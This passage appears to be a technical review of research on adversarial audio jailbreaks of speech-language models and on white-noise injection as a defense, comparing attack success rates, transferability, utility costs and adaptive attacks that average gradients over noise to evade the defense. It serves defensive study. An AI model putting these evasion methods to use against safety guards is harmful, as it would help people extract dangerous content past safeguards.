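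The encoder can't explain the differences in *SpeechGuard* either, because all four models share it. Djanibekov and colleagues also found differences between two public models that both use Whisper's encoder. Their attack succeeded on 92 percent of questions with LLaMA-Omni and 79 percent with Qwen2-Audio, and it needed fewer steps on LLaMA-Omni. So the language model and how its developers trained it and connected it to the encoder appear to make a large difference. Although LLaMA-Omni was easier to jailbreak, its answers were less harmful on average than Qwen2-Audio's, according to an automatic score.

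### Do perturbations work on other models?

Peri and colleagues also took the perturbed clips that they had made for one model and played them, without any defense, to the other three. The attack success rates were much lower:

| Tested on | Made on Flan-T5 (direct) | Made on Flan-T5 (transcription first) | Made on Mistral | Made on Mistral (safety-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (direct) | – | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
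| Flan-T5 (transcription first) | 6.0% | – | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Mistral | 17.8% | 14.2% | – | 19.5% |
| Mistral (safety-tuned) | 11.6% | 6.6% | 11.9% | – |

The average is about 8 percent. The outcome depended most on which model received the perturbation. The plain Mistral model was vulnerable to perturbations from every source, including both Flan-T5 models, while the direct Flan-T5 model resisted even those from the other Flan-T5 model. Attacks on Flan-T5 took more steps and produced louder perturbations, which may have helped them transfer to Mistral. The safety-tuned Mistral model was somewhat harder to jailbreak this way than the plain one, so text-based safety tuning may help a little against perturbations made for other models, even though it didn't help against those made for the model itself.

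These rates are probably higher than an outside attacker could expect. The four models share an encoder, a training method and most of their training data, which is why Peri and colleagues call the setting "grey-box". Their perturbations did worse than plain noise on SpeechGPT, a public model from another group. Chen and colleagues, using a different and much louder attack, also found no transfer in either direction between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, even though those two models share an encoder.

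Perturbations didn't carry over well to other questions on the same model either. For each question, Peri and colleagues tried ten perturbations that had worked on other questions, cutting or repeating them to match the length of the new clip, and counted a success if any of the ten worked. This jailbroke between 5.1 and 8.2 percent of clips, only slightly more than plain noise did. They point out that the mismatch in length may partly explain the low rate.

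These results suggest that the perturbations were closely fitted to one model and one recording. They also mean that the defense matters most against an attacker who has the model's weights, because an attacker without them would have succeeded at most 20 percent of the time without the defense, even on these closely related models.

### How far the result reaches

The attacker in the main defense test didn't know about the noise, so the table shows only that noise undoes attacks made without accounting for it. It doesn't show how hard it would be to make an attack that survives the noise. In a small test on one model, an attacker who prepared for the noise succeeded far more often, using a much louder perturbation.

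The judge's errors may also have made the defense look more effective than it was. Alexos and colleagues, who used a language model as a judge in a similar way, compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 answers and found that it caught only 65 percent of the unsafe ones. Without noise, a missed unsafe answer has little effect on the score, because the attack continues and the judge checks again at the next step, up to 100 times. With noise, the judge checks only once. If the judge in *SpeechGuard* missed as many, the 33 attacks that still succeeded at 60 dB would become about 51, or 8.5 percent of the originally successful attacks. Mistaking a safe answer for an unsafe one also favors the defense, because the attack then stops and is counted as a success, and it will probably seem to fail once noise is added. Correcting for these errors might raise the success rate with noise from 5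 percent to 8 or 10 percent, but the errors could hardly account for a fall from above 90 percent.

The high attack success rate without noise may not hold in other setups. Alexos and colleagues attacked a safety-trained model that used the same 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 as *SpeechGuard* and an encoder of similar design. Their attack took steps five times as large as those in *SpeechGuard*, but at most 50 of them, and the model still gave safe answers to about 81 percent of the questions. In *SpeechGuard*, attacks on the comparable model succeeded on 95 percent of the clips. The two studies differ in their training data, recordings and number of test questions, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Alexos and colleagues used only 66 questions, all in synthetic speech. The success rate above 90 percent therefore applies to the particular models and procedure in *SpeechGuard*,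 and the share of attacks that noise stops may vary just as much between setups.

The recordings were also limited to people reading prepared questions in American English. The test did not measure how the added noise would interact with background sounds, other accents or spontaneous speech.

Peri and colleagues withheld the models and training data out of concern about misuse, and they acknowledge that this limits replication. Nobody outside Amazon can rerun the test on the same four models, so independent evidence about noise injection has to come from other models and other attacks.

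## How loud must the noise be, and what does it cost?

Two studies measured how noise affects ordinary requests, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri and colleagues write that noise stops attacks "with minimal impact on the utility", while Djanibekov and colleagues write that it "inevitably degrades model performance". Loudness accounts for much of the difference. The quietest noise Djanibekov and colleagues used probably had more than ten times the power of the loudest noise at which Peri and colleagues measured helpfulness. But the figures in *SpeechGuard* also show more harm to utility than its summary suggests.

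### Light noise and helpful answers

Peri and colleagues picked 100 harmless questions at random from a public collection of written instructions, on subjects such as coding, logic and math, and had a speech synthesizer read them aloud. A language model then judged whether each answer was helpful, with and without white Gaussian noise. These are the numbers of helpful answers:

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
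|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (transcription first) | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral (safety-tuned) | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Peri and colleagues report that highly helpful models lose at most 15 percent of their helpfulness when noise is added. This figure is relative, since the safety-tuned Mistral model lost 12 of its 81 helpful answers, or about 15 percent. The Flan-T5 model, which was much less helpful to begin with, lost 12 of 42, or 29 percent.

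With only 100 questions, some of this could be chance. Every run used the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose noise spoiled 12 helpful answers and changed nothing else. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 2,000 tries. If noise instead spoiled 22 answers and improved 10, the net loss would be the same, but chance would produce a gap that large about once in 20 tries. Peri and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth for any one model. A score near 80 has a standard error of about 4 points. If the runs had used different questions, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 6, which would make a drop of 12 points borderline and a drop of 8 unremarkable.

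Still, the number of helpful answers fell in all six comparisons. Across the three models, it dropped from 202 out of 300 without noise to 178 at 60 dB and 170 at 30 dB. The comparisons share questions and clean runs, so they aren't independent evidence, but a real loss of roughly ten points is more plausible than no loss.

Noise at 60 dB led to 24 fewer helpful answers, compared with 32 fewer at 30 dB. The loss at 60 dB is strange because most listeners couldn't hear noise at that level behind the voice. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes even 40 dB as low noise. If noise reduced helpfulness by covering up words, 60 dB should have had almost no effect.

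One possible explanation is the synthetic voice. A synthesizer can leave the pauses between words almost perfectly silent. Speech encoders commonly work with the logarithm of the sound's energy, so even a faint hiss in those pauses can change their input a lot. The models were also trained to answer spoken questions from the same synthesizer, so their training may have included few questions with hiss. If this explanation is right, the loss should be smaller on real recordings, which already contain some noise. When the SNR is already 20 dB because of a room's background noise, adding noise 30 dB below the voice lowers it only to 19.6 dB. Repeating the helpfulness test with human speakers would be a simple way to check this guess.

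### Loud noise on Qwen2-Audio

Djanibekov and colleagues tested the defense on Qwen2-Audio. They took 246 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, covering eight topics such as bomb-making, hacking and suicide. Three synthetic voices, one male and two female, read each request, making 738 recordings. The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and could change each audio sample by at most 0.05. The researchers then added white noise at three fixed levels, 5/255, 15/255 and 25/255, a notation borrowed from attacks on images.

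The share of attacks blocked is 100 percent minus the attack success rate. Without any defense it was 20.5 percent, because some attacks failed anyway. To measure how much the noise hurt ordinary performance, the researchers had the model transcribe LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with a clean part and a harder part. They also tested it on about a tenth of AIR-Bench Chat, a set of more than 2,000 open-ended questions about speech, natural sounds and music, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from 1 to 10.

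| Defense | Attacks blocked | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Noise at 5/255 | 97.6% | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| Noise at 15/255 | 98.6% | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| Noise at 25/255 | 95.9% | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Denoiser | 99.2% | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |

The quietest noise provided nearly all of the protection, but the word error rate on clean speech kept rising as the noise got louder. It almost quadrupled between 5/255 and 25/255, while the share of attacks blocked fell slightly.

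Even a word error rate of 7.25 percent can affect many questions, because each question has several words. If errors were independent, a ten-word question would contain at least one wrong word 24 percent of the time without noise and 53 percent of the time with noise at 5/255. For the harder speech at the same noise level, the figure would be 91 percent. The real shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, and many errors are harmless. But one wrong word can ruin an answer. In an example from Peri and colleagues, a speaker asked how urbanization affects local water systems, and the model instead explained the organization of facts.

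Noise also made it harder for the model to recognize emotion. On short clips of dialogue labeled with seven emotions, the instruction-tuned Qwen2-Audio was right 27.4 percent of the time without noise, 24.7 percent at 5/255 and 15.6 percent at 25/255, which is close to the 14 percent expected from random guessing. The base version's accuracy fell from 54.6 to 49.9 percent. This loss matters because sensitivity to tone of voice is one of a speech-language model's main advantages over a system that only transcribes.

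The last row of the table is for a denoiser, a program that removes background noise. It blocked more attacks than any of the noise levels and did much less damage to transcription and chat. On emotion, it scored about the same as the quietest noise, slightly better for the instruction-tuned model (25.7 percent) and somewhat worse for the base model (49.9 percent, compared with 53.2). These results don't rule out noise injection, because Djanibekov and colleagues tried no noise quieter than 5/255. Since that level already blocked nearly every attack, a much quieter one might have worked about as well and done less damage.

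### Putting both studies on one scale

Converting the fixed levels to SNRs requires the standard deviation of the noise. The difficulty is that a level such as 5/255 could mean two things. It could be the standard deviation itself. Or it could be a limit $\epsilon$, with each noise value equally likely to fall anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Noise of this kind has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$, which makes it 4.8 dB quieter. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, the conversion is:

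| Level in *SPIRIT* | As a decimal | SNR if it is a limit | SNR if it is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.020 | 19 dB | 14 dB |
| 15/255 | 0.059 | 9 dB | 5 dB |
| 25/255 | 0.098 | 5 dB | 0 dB |

The limit is the more likely meaning, because Djanibekov and colleagues define $\epsilon$ as the largest change the attack may make to a sample. They also described the noise as uniformly distributed when they added it at 25/255 to recordings without an attack. They don't state the distribution for the defense, so the last column could still be correct. The volume of the speech matters just as much, since halving its amplitude to 0.05 lowers every figure in the table by 6 dB.

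*Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) provides a rough check on how loud the noise in *SPIRIT* was. It added white Gaussian noise to 200 clean recordings and transcribed them with two sizes of Whisper. The word error rate of the large model rose from 4.21 percent without noise to 15.34 percent at 0 dB, and that of the small one from 4.72 to 27.73 percent. Qwen2-Audio, which uses a Whisper encoder but a different language model, reached 27.88 percent at 25/255. This suggests that the loudest noise in *SPIRIT* was somewhere near 0 dB, which supports the conclusion that it was very loud but doesn't settle whether 25/255 is a standard deviation or a limit. A standard deviation seems to fit better, but a limit would also give about −1 dB if the audiobook recordings had an amplitude of 0.05.

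Based on the figures in the table, the quietest noise in *SPIRIT* had 13 to 38 times the power of the 30 dB noise in *SpeechGuard*, and the loudest had roughly 300 to 1,000 times as much. Transcription got worse, as expected with noise this loud.

Some of the disagreement also comes from how the studies describe their results. At 5/255, the average chat score fell by 12 percent. At 30 dB, the models in *SpeechGuard* lost between 10 and 29 percent of their helpful answers. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the figures don't justify calling one loss minimal and the other serious.

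The effect of noise also depends on the task. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise to recordings that models had to reason about. The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3 and a Qwen2.5 model held down to 0 dB and fell sharply only with louder noise. Benchmarks of this kind typically give the question as text, so the noise affects only the recording. In a spoken conversation, the noise is added to the question itself. So although the helpfulness test in *SpeechGuard* is small, it is closer to how people would use a defended voice assistant than either the chat score or the reasoning test.

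### Could garbled answers inflate the share of attacks blocked?

Djanibekov and colleagues judged these attacks with their phrase list, which usually counts a nonsensical answer as a blocked attack. Loud noise makes such answers more likely, so the reported share of blocked attacks may be too high at the noise levels with the worst word error rates. In one of their published examples of a successful defense, which used a different method on LLaMA-Omni, the model's answer ends by repeating "taxes legally pay taxes legally pay".

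The phrase list can also make the defense look worse than it is. If the model mishears a harmful request as a harmless one and starts its answer with "Sure", the answer counts as a jailbreak. This might explain why the loudest noise blocked fewer attacks than the middle level. Across 738 recordings, the percentages correspond to about 10 surviving attacks at 15/255 and 30 at 25/255, a difference probably too large to be chance. Noise at 25/255 without an attack produced no jailbreaks under the same kind of scoring, which is some evidence against mishearing as the explanation. But the attacked recordings also contain the perturbation, which makes the words harder to recognize, so mishearing could still contribute.

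Most of the rise from 20.5 percent to above 95 percent is probably real. Djanibekov and colleagues also added noise to the harmful requests without an attack and transcribed them with Whisper. At 25/255, Whisper got between 0.3 and 4 percent of the words wrong, depending on the topic. Qwen2-Audio got 28 percent wrong on clean audiobook speech with the same level of noise added. Whisper may transcribe noisy speech more accurately, and the synthetic voices may have been clearer or louder than the audiobook readers. Even so, the requests in the attack test were probably easier to understand under noise than the LibriSpeech figures suggest.

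The denoiser is further evidence that stopping these attacks doesn't require making the speech unintelligible. It blocked 99.2 percent of attacks while raising the word error rate on clean speech only from 2.64 to 3.40 percent. A relevance check like the one in *SpeechGuard* would help show how many of the blocked attacks ended in a real refusal.

### Why the same level costs some speakers more

All of these figures are averages. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested individual recordings, searching for the lowest SNR at which Qwen2-Audio still got no more than 10 percent of the words wrong. This threshold varied widely between recordings, even within one type of noise. They used background noise and music, sometimes with added echo, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to white noise.

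They also tested how well the SNR alone predicts the damage by sorting recordings into four groups, from perfect transcripts to those with more than 30 percent of the words wrong. The exact SNR predicted the right group for only 65 percent of recordings. So setting the noise by SNR, as *SpeechGuard* does, doesn't give everyone the same chance of being understood. The results on LibriSpeech also suggest this, since noise at 5/255 raised the word error rate by about 5 points on clean speech and by 16 on harder speech.

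The model rarely detects its own errors on noisy audio. When Javadi and colleagues prompted Qwen2-Audio to predict whether it could transcribe a noisy recording reliably, it usually predicted that it could, even for recordings where it got many words wrong. Adding one reliable and one unreliable example helped only a little. So when noise garbles a speaker's question, the model will often give a confident answer to a different one.

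This drawback may be avoidable. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the four groups from the encoder's features, before the model writes anything. It reached an average F1 score of 81 percent and added almost no computation. A defender could run a similar classifier after adding the noise and ask the speaker to repeat the question when it predicts a bad result. Repeating the question would be a nuisance, but less harmful than a wrong answer. Nobody in these studies tried the combination, and the classifier would first need training on white noise.

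### Which levels does the evidence support?

For perturbations as quiet as those in *SpeechGuard*, the evidence supports noise between about 48 and 30 dB. Noise louder than the 48 dB setting did not consistently improve protection. The measured loss of helpfulness was about the same at 60 and 30 dB, so there is no clear reason to prefer the quietest setting. Peri and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness at 48 or 24 dB, though the loss at 48 dB is probably not much larger than at 30 dB.

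The perturbations in *SPIRIT* were probably much louder. The limit of 0.05 per sample is half the amplitude of the speech in the example above. Averaged over the eight topics, Whisper got about 11 percent of the words wrong in the attacked recordings, close to the 12 percent with random noise at 50/255. This is only indirect evidence of loudness, because a perturbation optimized against a Whisper encoder may cause more errors than equally loud random noise. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), optimized perturbations 40 dB below the speech raised Whisper's word error rate by 35 to 89 points, although Whisper was robust to white noise.

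Against these attacks, noise at 5/255, or roughly 14 to 19 dB, worked well but did substantial damage to ordinary speech. The most useful question *SPIRIT* leaves open is whether quieter noise, at 30 dB, would have been enough. Neither study supports going louder than 5/255, since the higher levels did far more damage to ordinary speech and blocked about the same share of attacks.

Nearly inaudible noise may not work on every system. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested Gaussian noise as a defense for neural networks that clean up speech. The noise gave reasonable protection only when it was loud enough to hurt the networks' normal performance. For a new speech-language model, it makes sense to start at 48 dB and gradually make the noise louder until the attack success rate stops falling, checking at every step how many spoken questions still get a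 helpful answer.

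## Does noise still work against stronger or forewarned attackers?

Noise is much less effective against an attacker who prepares for it. In *SpeechGuard*, ordinary attacks on one Flan-T5 model succeeded 2.5 percent of the time when noise was added at 24 dB SNR. An adaptive attacker, who optimized the perturbation with the noise in place, succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. The adaptive attack needed a perturbation loud enough to hear, which Peri and colleagues count in the defense's favor. Later studies also found attacks that work despite noise, even though they weren't designed to overcome it.

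### The adaptive test

Peri and colleagues ran this test on the Flan-T5 model that learned transcription first, using the loudest noise in their study. The attacker still had at most 100 steps, but each step was ten times as large because the attack needed larger steps to succeed against the noise.

| | No defense | Noise at 24 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate after 50 steps | about 80% | about 60% |
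| Attack success rate after 100 steps | 90.9% | 68.2% |
| Average SPR | 60 dB | 10 dB |

If the test used the same 176 clips as the main defense test, 160 attacks succeeded without the defense and 120 with it. In that case, the noise reduced the adaptive attacker's successes by a quarter, compared with 97.5 percent for an unprepared attacker.

The fall in SPR from 60 to 10 dB means the perturbation had 100,000 times the energy and about 316 times the amplitude. At 10 dB its amplitude is almost a third of the voice's, so listeners would certainly notice it, though they could probably still follow the words. Olivier and Raj's adaptive attacker needed a similar level, 14 dB, against a speech recognizer trained on noisy speech.

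The 10 dB figure is hard to reconcile with the settings in the paper. The attack takes 100 steps of 0.0001, so no sample can move by more than 0.01. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the SPR could not fall below 20 dB. An average of 10 dB would require recordings with an amplitude of about 0.03 or less, even if each sample moved in the same direction at every step. The recordings may have been very quiet, or the attack may have used settings the paper doesn't mention. Even at 20 dB, the perturbation would be 100 times larger than without the defense and easy to hear.

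The success rate was still rising when the attack ended, and Peri and colleagues warn that an attacker with a larger budget could do better. Between steps 50 and 100, the attack broke about a fifth of the clips still unbroken at step 50. At that pace, it would match the undefended rate of 90.9 percent after roughly 370 steps. This projection is crude because it uses only two points, and the rate might level off sooner. But a few hundred steps is not a large budget, since Djanibekov and colleagues allowed their attack up to 1,000.

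### Does the louder sound decide the outcome?

Noise at 24 dB has about 63 times the amplitude of a perturbation at 60 dB, but only a fifth of the amplitude of one at 10 dB. So it is tempting to think that an attack fails when the noise is louder and succeeds when the perturbation is louder. These are the results for the same Flan-T5 model:

| Attacker | Noise (SNR) | Noise amplitude ÷ perturbation amplitude | Attack success rate with noise |
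|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 24 dB | about 63 | 2.5% |
| Unprepared | 60 dB | about 1 | 8.1% |
| Adaptive | 24 dB | about 0.2 | 68.2% |

The rule fits the top and bottom rows but not the middle one, where the two sounds are about equally loud. By the rule, the noise should have stopped about half of the attacks in that row, but it stopped more than nine in ten.

The bottom row is also less informative than it looks, because the adaptive attacker's perturbation was both louder and prepared for the noise. Researchers could separate these effects by adding noise to a loud perturbation that wasn't prepared for it. Several studies have done roughly this, with mixed results.

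In the study by Djanibekov and colleagues, the perturbations could change each sample by up to 0.05, while the quietest noise had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.02. Perturbations close to the 0.05 limit would have been about two to four times as large as the noise, yet only 2.4 percent of attacks succeeded.

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2027), which first appeared online in 2025, tested perturbations hidden in harmless spoken phrases, using 23 harmful requests and adding noise to the finished recordings. The table gives the attack success rates, with the number of successes in parentheses:

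| Model | No noise | 20 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 69.6% (16) | 73.9% (17) | 65.2% (15) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87.0% (20) | 30.4% (7) | 34.8% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.3% (18) | 52.2% (12) | 26.1% (6) |

With only 23 requests, each one changes the success rate by 4.3 percentage points. Phi-4's results changed by just one request in either direction, so they are not evidence that noise at 20 dB helps the attacker. For the same reason, it isn't clear that 10 dB was worse than 20 dB for the smaller Qwen model. A success rate of 73.9 percent on 23 requests has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 54 to 88 percent.

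On the smaller Qwen model, noise at 20 dB stopped 13 of 20 successful attacks, which is very unlikely to be chance. On the larger Qwen model, successes fell from 18 to 6 at 10 dB, which is probably also a real effect, but the drop to 12 at 20 dB could be chance. So noise gave the Qwen models some protection and Phi-4 little or none. Both noise levels are louder than any in *SpeechGuard*, and 42 percent of attacks across the three models still succeeded at 10 dB.

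The perturbations were probably much louder than the noise, since they could change a sample by up to 0.2, twice the amplitude of the example speech. That would explain the results on Phi-4 but not those on the Qwen models. Mishearing is less likely to explain the drops in success rate here than in other tests, because the spoken phrase was harmless and the noise had no harmful question to obscure.

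A perturbation made to work on many recordings seems especially hard to disrupt. *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gaussian noise lowered the success rate of one such perturbation on Qwen2-Audio only from 92.31 to 91.35 percent, a difference of one request out of 104. Two other kinds of attack in the same test became more successful with noise.

Wang and colleagues do not report how loud the noise was, which makes this result hard to use. The noise may have been very faint, but even noise at 60 dB stopped most attacks in *SpeechGuard*. Each recording also came with a typed prompt, which noise in the audio can't affect.

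The most likely reason for the difference is that a reusable perturbation has to work on recordings the attacker never optimized it for. Two spoken questions differ far more than a recording and a slightly noisy copy of it, so a perturbation that works on both questions can't depend on the exact value of every audio sample. The perturbations in *SpeechGuard*, by contrast, rarely worked on other questions.

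If this is right, how much variation an attack can tolerate matters more than how loud it is. Research on the shape of perturbations also suggests that loudness isn't the only factor. Chen and colleagues found that, in the lower frequency bands, cutting a solid block out of a perturbation did more damage than removing scattered pieces with the same energy.

### How should researchers test a random defense?

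Random defenses are easy to overrate because randomness interferes with the usual way of building an attack, which is to follow the gradient. Fresh noise makes the gradient somewhat different on every run, so the gradient from a single run can point in a poor direction. The attack may then fail even though a successful perturbation exists.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied this problem in image classifiers. Their remedy is to optimize the average result over the noise instead of the result for one draw. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, $x$ the recording, $\delta$ the perturbation and $n$ the noise, then

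$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_n[L(x + \delta + n)] = \mathbb{E}_n[\nabla_\delta L(x + \delta + n)].$$

The gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by averaging over several noise draws at each step, as Olivier and Raj's attacker did. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so sixteen draws leave a quarter of the error of a single draw but take sixteen times as much computation.

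Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine published defenses relied on gradients being missing, misleading or otherwise unusable. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), that defense had come second in a 2017 competition, but its developers hadn't considered an attacker with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy under attack to zero.

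Attackers can sometimes overcome random defenses by averaging over only a few draws. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), random changes to the image seemed to protect models that label each part of it, but the protection disappeared once the attacker averaged over ten draws.

How much a defense damages a finished attack is a poor guide to how well it will stop a prepared attacker, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates. When they removed the perturbation from a random block covering half of the frequency range, the attack success rate averaged 1.5 percent. They then made new perturbations restricted from the start to a random selection of about half the frequency components, and these succeeded 86 percent of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the first test removed a solid block, while the second used a scattered selection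 and only 20 requests. Perturbations confined to one or two frequency bands also did much worse, succeeding 0 to 40 percent of the time.

The adaptive attack in *SpeechGuard* may not have been as strong as possible. Peri and colleagues mention larger steps but no averaging over noise draws, and they set no explicit limit on the size of the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues argue that an attack with no size limit should eventually succeed every time, so a lower rate suggests that the attack needs improvement. This argument doesn't fully apply to speech-language models, because a jailbreak must be relevant as well as unsafe, and a very loud perturbation could drown out the question. Even without the defense, the attack succeeded only 90.9 percent of the time. But some of the remaining gap of 23 points may be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defense.

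An error in the opposite direction is also possible. If the adaptive attack also stopped at its first success, fresh noise at every step gave it up to 100 chances to succeed by luck. Plain noise at 30 dB jailbroke 1.7 percent of this model's questions within three tries. If every question were equally vulnerable, 100 tries would jailbreak about 44 percent without any attack. The true figure is probably much lower, because a few borderline questions likely account for most of the unsafe answers. Peri and colleagues don't report whether the finished recordings still worked with new noise.

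*Stochastic Security* (2020) raises the same concern about image classifiers, where one unlucky draw can make a defense look broken. Its defense averages over many random runs, and the paper used 150 runs to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Noise injection returns the answer from a single run, so the most useful figure is the share of noise draws that lead to an unsafe answer. A researcher could run each finished recording with 100 new draws to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. This would show how often the attack works on the first attempt and how quickly repeated attempts would succeed.

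The noise tests on harmless phrases and reusable perturbations did not include adaptive attackers. An attacker who knows about the noise can always ignore it, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as well as the unprepared one. The attack success rates in those tests are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for an adaptive attacker. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) similarly warns that attackers who know about noise reduction and audio compression could design attacks to bypass them.

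### When does it help to make an attack audible?

Peri and colleagues point out that even when an adaptive attacker evades the defense, the perturbation becomes easier to hear. This helps if someone other than the attacker hears the recording and can act on it. For example, an attacker might hide a perturbation in a video or voice message that someone else plays near their assistant. That person would not notice inaudible noise, but they might stop the recording if they heard a harsh hiss at a third of the voice's amplitude.

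Forcing an attacker to use a louder perturbation helps much less when the attacker is the user. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can upload a recording directly, and nobody else needs to hear it. The test in *SpeechGuard*, where the speaker asks the harmful question aloud, is most naturally read this way. The words would alarm anyone who heard the recording, whether or not they noticed the perturbation, so the attacker gains little by keeping the perturbation quiet.

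Secrecy matters more when the spoken words are harmless, but an audible perturbation may not reveal the attack. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, five people in a blind listening test each heard 66 attacked recordings and identified the harmless phrase correctly all 330 times. The test used only two phrases, so repetition may have helped. The perturbations could cause noticeable distortion, but listeners might easily attribute it to a poor microphone or a bad connection.

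A service could automatically check for noisy recordings and catch audible perturbations even when no person is listening. But a filter based on loudness alone would also reject some ordinary users calling from cars and busy streets, because a perturbation at 10 dB SPR carries as much energy as background noise at 10 dB SNR. For the louder perturbation to put the attacker at a disadvantage, the service would need to distinguish it from ordinary noise.

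## Can the added noise itself cause unsafe answers?

Added noise can cause unsafe answers, although the risk varies greatly between models. Noise injection changes every recording, including harmful questions that carry no attack and that the model would have refused without the noise. If the model was close to complying, a little noise may be enough to make it comply. On most tested models, white noise made little difference or made unsafe answers rarer. But on SALMONN-13B, an open model, it raised the share of harmful questions that got an unsafe answer from 31 to 54 percent.

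### Plain noise in SpeechGuard

As a baseline for their attack, Peri and colleagues added plain noise to each clip three times and counted the clip as jailbroken if any of the three answers was unsafe. They tested their own four models and SpeechGPT, a public model based on Llama-7B.

Noise injection uses only one draw per request, so the three-try rates overstate the risk of a single request. If each draw independently has the same chance $p$ of producing an unsafe answer, the three-try rate is $q = 1 - (1-p)^3$, which gives $p = 1 - (1-q)^{1/3}$. The last two columns of the table show the resulting values of $p$.

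| Model | Any of three draws, 30 dB | Any of three draws, 60 dB | One draw, 30 dB | One draw, 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (direct) | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Flan-T5 (transcription first) | 1.7% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Mistral | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Mistral (safety-tuned) | 7.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.3% | 22.2% | 7.3% | 8.0% |

The single-draw figures are minimums because some questions are surely more borderline than others, so the same clips will tend to fail repeatedly. If every clip failed on either all three draws or none, the single-draw rate would equal the three-try rate. The true single-draw rate for SpeechGPT at 30 dB is therefore between 7 and 20 percent.

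These rates support the earlier suggestion that the few unsafe answers left at 30 dB have little to do with the attack. At the single-draw rates, noise alone would produce about 6 unsafe answers on the attacked clips at 30 dB, which matches the reconstructed count. At 60 dB it would produce about 5, but 33 attacks still succeeded. If the last few unsafe answers at 30 dB come from the noise, making it louder can't remove them.

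Whether the defense helps overall depends on how common attacks are. For the safety-tuned Mistral model, noise at 30 dB causes unsafe answers to about 2.5 percent of plain harmful questions, and it lowers the success rate of optimized perturbations by about 92 percentage points. The two effects cancel out when about one harmful request in 38 carries a perturbation. If attacks are rarer than that, the noise causes more unsafe answers than it prevents.

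That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the baseline leaves out every clip that the model had already answered unsafely. It therefore can't show how often noise turns an unsafe answer into a refusal. For the Mistral models, those clips are up to a fifth of the total.

### Was the noise to blame on SpeechGPT?

Noise may not be the main cause of SpeechGPT's high failure rate. The model failed on about 32 of 158 clips at 30 dB and about 35 at 60 dB, even though the noise at 30 dB had a thousand times the power. If noise were weakening the model's refusals, the louder noise should have caused more failures.

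SpeechGPT's answers may vary from run to run even without noise. Many language models pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal once and an unsafe answer the next time. SpeechGPT gave a safe and relevant answer to only 44 percent of the original clips, and some of those answers may have been safe by chance. Running the same 158 clips three more times without noise would show how much of the 20 percent comes from this variation, but Peri and colleagues describe no such control.

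The judge also had three chances to mistake a safe answer for an unsafe one. This can't have happened often with plain refusals, since the direct Flan-T5 model scored only 0.3 percent at 60 dB. But SpeechGPT's answers are often off topic, which makes them harder to judge than refusals.

Per try, plain noise jailbroke SpeechGPT about as often as perturbations transferred from other models. Perturbations made on the two Flan-T5 models succeeded on 6.3 and 10.4 percent of clips with one try per clip, while plain noise succeeded on 20 to 22 percent with three tries. This suggests that on SpeechGPT the transferred perturbations acted like any other small disturbance.

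### Background sound on nine models

A much larger test also suggests that white noise has little overall effect on SpeechGPT. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had a speech synthesizer read 2,497 explicitly harmful questions and mixed in crowd noise, machine noise or white noise. They ran each recording once and counted an answer as a successful jailbreak if a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled it harmful and it was longer than 50 words. They scored all the questions, including those the model had answered unsafely without noise, so their figures show the net effect of the noise.

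The stated SNR is −30 dB. Taken literally, this would mean the noise had a thousand times the power of the speech, and the questions would be unintelligible. It probably means the noise was 30 dB quieter than the speech, which would match the 30 dB setting in *SpeechGuard*.

The table gives the attack success rate without noise and the change in percentage points for each type of noise.

| Model | No noise | Crowd | Machine | White |
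|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
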